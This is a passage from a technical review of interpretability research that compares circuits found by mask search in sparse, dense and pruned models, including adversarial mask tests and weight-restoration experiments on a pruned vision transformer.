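| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The share of interpretable weights was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. Effect size may explain part of the gap. In the dense models, removing a weight hardly ever changed the loss by 0.0001 or more, and a rule for a smaller effect may be harder to confirm.

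This evidence supports sparse training and doesn't rely on a mask search. The method changes only one weight at a time, so it can't pick a set of changes that happen to cancel out. It shows when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes or how it works with others. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights did not pass reliably.

### Removing some parts and leaving others on

Another response to the replication is to keep the mask search but make the test harder. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler pieces, reported similar problems in a comment under the post. When a search can turn off many parts at once, it can remove parts that matter but cancel each other out. Suppose part A adds 5 to the score of the right answer and part B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look unnecessary, but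 removing only A lowers the score by 5.

The proposed remedy is to remove only some of the parts outside the circuit at a time, rather than all of them together. These parts can be chosen at random, which will often separate A from B, or adversarially, using gradient ascent to find the combination that raises the loss most. A circuit passes only if it works whichever of the other parts are on. According to the comment, this makes it unnecessary to freeze LayerNorm, presumably because a circuit that depends on a shrunken stream fails when other parts are left on.

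Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained in the ordinary way. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. A mask then has one switch for each of these subcomponents, about 10,000 of which the model uses. If g is a subcomponent's importance, from 0 to 1, its mask value is

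m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a number from 0 to 1, set at random or by the adversary. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on. One with g = 0 can be anywhere between off and on, so the test includes partial removal.

In "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a circuit for this prediction in three ways:

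| How the search treated other parts | Circuit size | "her", others off | "her", others random | "her", others adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All off | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | not given | not given | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit includes real parts of the mechanism but leaves out most of what the prediction depends on, including parts that suppress other answers. One of its paths carries the femaleness of "princess", and another detects a verb likely to precede a pronoun. The circuit also works when "lady" replaces "princess". All of this holds in the larger circuit, where nearly the same parts form the two strongest paths. These results make the small circuit look convincing, but it gave the prediction a higher probability than the full model did, which was a warning sign that it was incomplete.

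A second prompt, "< u , v", shows how testing a circuit with everything else off can mislead. The model should close the bracket, and it assigns a probability of 0.547 to doing so. Removing certain attention outputs in layer 1 from the full model reduces this probability to 0.015. Removing the same outputs from the large circuit with everything else off leaves it at about 1, which would suggest that they are unnecessary. With the adversary, removing them lowers it to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

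Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects a large share of published work on finding circuits with masks. Their examples make this plausible, but they fitted each mask to a single prompt and did not test sparse models. A mask that has to work on hundreds of prompts has less freedom. The random search also did no better than the plain one against the adversary, so removing random subsets may not be enough.

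An adversary can also be too strict, because it can break a good circuit by combining parts in ways that never occur in the intact model and by using small, normally harmless effects. The comment under Drori's post therefore recommends limiting the adversary to one combination per batch of text. Even with this restriction, the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model was robust only to a weak adversary. The decomposition's KL divergence from the full model was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320.

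Bushnaq and colleagues give no firm rule for how strong the adversary should be, but suggest basing its strength on the removals researchers expect to make. This choice affects how large a circuit appears. They used only four steps both to find the 150-part circuit and to test it, and the circuit still gave "her" a lower probability than the full model did, so a stronger adversary would probably require more parts.

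## Whether pruning a vision transformer simplifies its circuits

Training a transformer with few weights can give smaller circuits, but it takes far more compute than training a dense model of similar ability. Removing weights from a finished model takes much less compute. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang tested whether pruning a vision transformer also simplifies its circuits. The pruned model's weights fell into clearer groups, but its circuits had no fewer nodes.

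### Pruned models and a retrained control

The model, DeiT-III, is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It has the same dimensions as BERT-base, with 84.9 million weights in its 12 layers, and sorts images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, mainly with Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the size of its input.

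Each pruned model then went through the training images twice more, with the removed weights held at zero. Some models trained on the correct labels and others on the dense model's predictions (distillation). The dense model classifies 83.7% of images correctly. After retraining on labels, the 70% model reached 80.4% and the 90% model 61.5%.

Retraining can change a model's internals even if nothing is pruned, so Zhang also retrained the dense model on labels in the same way, keeping all its weights. This control scored 81.6%, so retraining alone lowered the score by about two points.

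The control matters most for measures of single neurons. One measure scores how well the neurons with the most influence on a class separate its images from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the last layer, the average was 0.853 for the dense model and 0.791 for the 70% model retrained on labels. Retraining alone lowered the dense model's score further, to 0.773, so without the control one would wrongly blame pruning for the drop.

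An older study of ResNet-50, an image network without attention, also found that pruning did little to make single neurons easier to interpret. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) counted the units that respond to a concept people can recognise. Pruning never raised this number, and left it unchanged until accuracy began to fall.

### Making the circuits comparable

Zhang trained a node mask for each of 100 classes to find the circuit used to decide whether an image belongs to that class. A node that the mask turns off outputs its average at that token position. Two of Zhang's three main precautions address problems that Drori had found in circuits from sparse language models.

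The search rewards a circuit for reproducing the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. When Zhang used labels instead, a mask could teach the model a rule it didn't have. In one test, the circuit had to label images of one class as an unrelated class, such as pizza as zebra. Circuits with 19% of the dense model's nodes did this with 92.9% accuracy on new images, much like Drori's circuit for a nonsense task. Using the model's own decisions removes the reward for such rules, though a circuit could still reach the same decisions through a different computation.

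Zhang also limits how much LayerNorm can amplify a small circuit. Instead of dividing the residual stream by its current spread, s, Zhang's version divides it by

max(s_full, s)

where s_full is the spread in the full model on the same image. If the spread falls from 20 to 2, LayerNorm still divides by 20. If it rises to 30, LayerNorm divides by 30. Always dividing by s_full would be simpler, but some averages made the stream so large that the calculation overflowed, and nine circuits collapsed to no nodes at all.

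Finally, Zhang compares circuits that match their own models equally well. The measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a heavily pruned model recognises the class in only 20 of 100 test images. A circuit that always answers "no" agrees with the model 80% of the time, but chance agreement is also 80%, so Cohen's κ is 0. For each class, Zhang finds the lowest κ among the models' trained circuits, then trims every circuit to the fewest nodes that still reach that value.

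The difference in circuit size also depended on the order of the training images. When the search always processed all images of the class first, circuits in the distilled 90% model were 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense model's. With a shuffled order, the difference on the same 20 classes was 1.46 points. Zhang used one shuffled order throughout.

### A more modular weight graph

The weights of a network form a graph in which each nonzero weight connects two nodes. The graph is modular if it splits into clusters with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them. This is a narrower idea than the specialised or reusable modules that Csordás and colleagues looked for, because it doesn't depend on what a cluster computes.

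Zhang treats each MLP as a graph of 4,608 nodes: 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs. An algorithm called spectral clustering divides the graph into 12 clusters, V₁ to V₁₂. The normalised cut then measures how much they are connected:

cut = Σᵢ (weight leaving Vᵢ) / (total weight on the connections of Vᵢ's nodes)

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the cut can range from 0, for completely separate clusters, to 12. The modularity gap is the average cut for copies of the graph with shuffled weights, minus the cut for the original graph. A larger gap means a more modular graph.

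The gap was 0.27 for the dense model, 0.54 at 70% pruning and 1.03 at 90%. It was also 0.27 for the retrained dense model, so pruning caused the increase. But 1.03 is small on a scale of 12. It means that, on average, the share of a cluster's weight that leads out of it is about nine percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies.

Most of the increase comes from which weights survive. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights among their existing positions, the gap was 0.33 at both 10% and 70% pruning and 0.48 at 90%. Very small clusters also rose from 20% to about 40% of all clusters. Every cluster counts equally in the cut, so the very small ones may account for some of the increase, although they contain at most 1.5% of the nodes.

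The result agrees with earlier work on smaller networks. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan, Hod and colleagues, 2020) found that trained and pruned networks were more modular than networks with the same weights shuffled, but still "rather monolithic" in absolute terms. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) showed that training can also encourage modularity directly, with little loss of accuracy.

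### Fewer weights but no fewer nodes

If a more modular graph meant simpler decisions, the circuits should have become smaller. Counted in nodes, they did not:

| Model | Circuit size (% of nodes) | Difference from dense, in points (95% interval) | Classes with a smaller circuit than in the dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0 | – | – |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 15.6 | +0.57 (0.37 to 0.78) | 30 of 100 |
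| 70% pruned, labels | 15.8 | +0.75 (0.50 to 1.00) | 31 of 100 |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 15.9 | +0.84 (0.36 to 1.31) | 35 of 100 |
| 90% pruned, labels | 15.8 | +0.72 (0.23 to 1.19) | 32 of 100 |

Circuits in the dense model have about 11,100 nodes on average, and those in the pruned models have 400 to 600 more. The circuits overlap about as much after pruning as before. In the dense model, 2.7% of all nodes appear in at least 90 of the 100 circuits, compared with 2.8% to 3.1% in the pruned models.

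The same circuits contain far fewer weights after pruning. A circuit has about 19 million weights in the dense model, roughly 6 million at 70% pruning (about 3 times fewer) and roughly 2 million at 90% (about 9 times fewer).

A circuit can gain nodes and still lose weights because Wanda removes the same share of weights from every row. A node with 768 inputs keeps about 77 of them at 90% pruning, so if a circuit grows from 100 such nodes to 105, its input weights still fall from 76,800 to about 8,100. The circuits have fewer weights only because the whole model does. Their share of the surviving weights rose slightly, from 22.8% to 24.2% at 70% pruning and 24.9% at 90%.

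The results better support the conclusion that the circuits did not shrink than the conclusion that they grew, because the direction of the difference depends on the LayerNorm limit. On 20 classes, the distilled models' circuits were 0.77 points (70%) and 0.29 points (90%) larger than the dense model's with the limit, but 0.18 and 2.32 points smaller without it. Neither decrease is clearly different from zero, and the masks tested without the limit had been trained with it. A search that allowed rescaling from the start might give a different result.

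Pruned models are also more fragile, which could make their circuits look larger, because a fragile model may need extra nodes in its circuit just to withstand the removal of the others. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their average activations, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% models kept about half and the 90% models kept almost none. When Zhang instead used activations from images of another class, the distilled 70% model's circuits were still 1.09 points larger, but the difference at 90% nearly disappeared.

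The comparison between dense and pruned models is more informative than the absolute circuit sizes, which depend on the sparsity penalty. Doubling the penalty reduced the share of nodes in the circuits by about 7 percentage points in both dense and pruned models and left κ unchanged, so 15% is not the smallest share of nodes that can reproduce a decision.

### Putting the weights back

A circuit can reproduce a model's decisions without containing what the model relies on, so Zhang also tested the dense model's circuits in a different way:

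1. Find a class's circuit in the dense model.
2. Remove 70% of the model's weights, without retraining, and measure how far the log-probability of the correct class falls on images of that class.
3. Put back removed weights that connect two nodes in the circuit, and measure how much of the fall this undoes.
4. Repeat step 3 with the same number of weights from elsewhere.

Each restoration puts back about 3 million weights, or 3.6% of those in the layers. Restoring a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from pruning with Wanda, summed over the 100 classes, and 81% after magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators, the worst-affected class, fell from 92% to 48%, and restoring that class's own circuit returned it to 92%.

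To check whether the weights in a circuit are simply important for every class, Zhang restored equal numbers of weights inside and outside the circuit, matched by layer and by pruning score. For Wanda, restoring the weights inside undid 94% of the damage, compared with 8% for those outside. Restoring the top weights from the best ranking by class-specific importance, which needs no circuit, undid 65%, compared with 95% for the circuit in the same test.

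These results strengthen the case for node circuits because the mask search used an intact network, replacing the nodes it switched off with averages and limiting LayerNorm. The restoration test changes weights in a pruned network, so a circuit that worked only because of those averages would have no particular reason to contain the right weights. A prediction based on the circuit held outside the conditions of the search, as did the prediction of errors on long lists based on the bracket-counting circuit.

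The test shows what a class depends on, but not how the model uses it. The 30% of weights that survived pruning, inside and outside the circuit, kept working throughout. The test also doesn't identify individual nodes with certainty, since two searches for the same class had an intersection over union of only 0.65. Zhang ran it only on the dense model's circuits, so it doesn't directly support the pruned models' circuits, which the size comparison also depends on.

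### Sparse training and later pruning

These findings seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, whose sparsely trained models had circuits about 16 times smaller than a dense model's. The unit of measurement explains part of the conflict, because Gao and colleagues count edges, and Zhang's pruned circuits are also much smaller when measured in weights. But it can't explain all of it, since Drori usually found smaller circuits in sparse models even when counting nodes.

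Zhang suggests that a model trained with few weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Wanda and magnitude scores also do not distinguish between classes, so nothing in pruning favours a separate circuit for each class. This explanation is plausible but untested, and other differences between the studies could matter. Gao and colleagues studied language models on Python code, kept far fewer weights and let removed weights return during training. Zhang studied image classification and fixed the mask before a brief retraining. Training DeiT-III with few weights from the start would test the explanation more directly.

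Some evidence suggests that a model need not start out sparse to end up with simpler circuits. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo with a penalty on the number of connections between tokens. Attention kept under 0.5% of these connections, with almost no rise in loss. Circuits for tasks such as IOI then needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. Only 40% to 50% of the most important heads in GPT-2 were the same as before, which suggests that training had reorganised the computation. This method makes attention patterns sparse rather than weights, though. The study also lacks the kind of control that Zhang used, because it compared the circuits with those of the original models, not with those of models trained further without the penalty.

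A densely trained model can also have circuits with fewer edges when it is described in different units, and a mask over the original nodes could not find these circuits. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a trained weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, circuits made of these units needed fewer edges than circuits from exact factorisations with dense A and B.

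Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with factorised versions, trained the remaining values further, and compared the model with one trained sparsely from scratch. Both had 26.8 million nonzero weights in these matrices, about 68% sparsity, and nearly the same loss. Their circuits for the greater-than and pronoun tasks needed similar numbers of edges. On IOI and a task about Python documentation, removing the factorised model's circuits hurt performance, while removing the sparsely trained model's circuits hardly hurt it or even improved it. Sparse training from scratch therefore had no clear advantage at this moderate sparsity, though the model trained that way saw only 2.9 billion tokens and may have learned IOI and the documentation task poorly.
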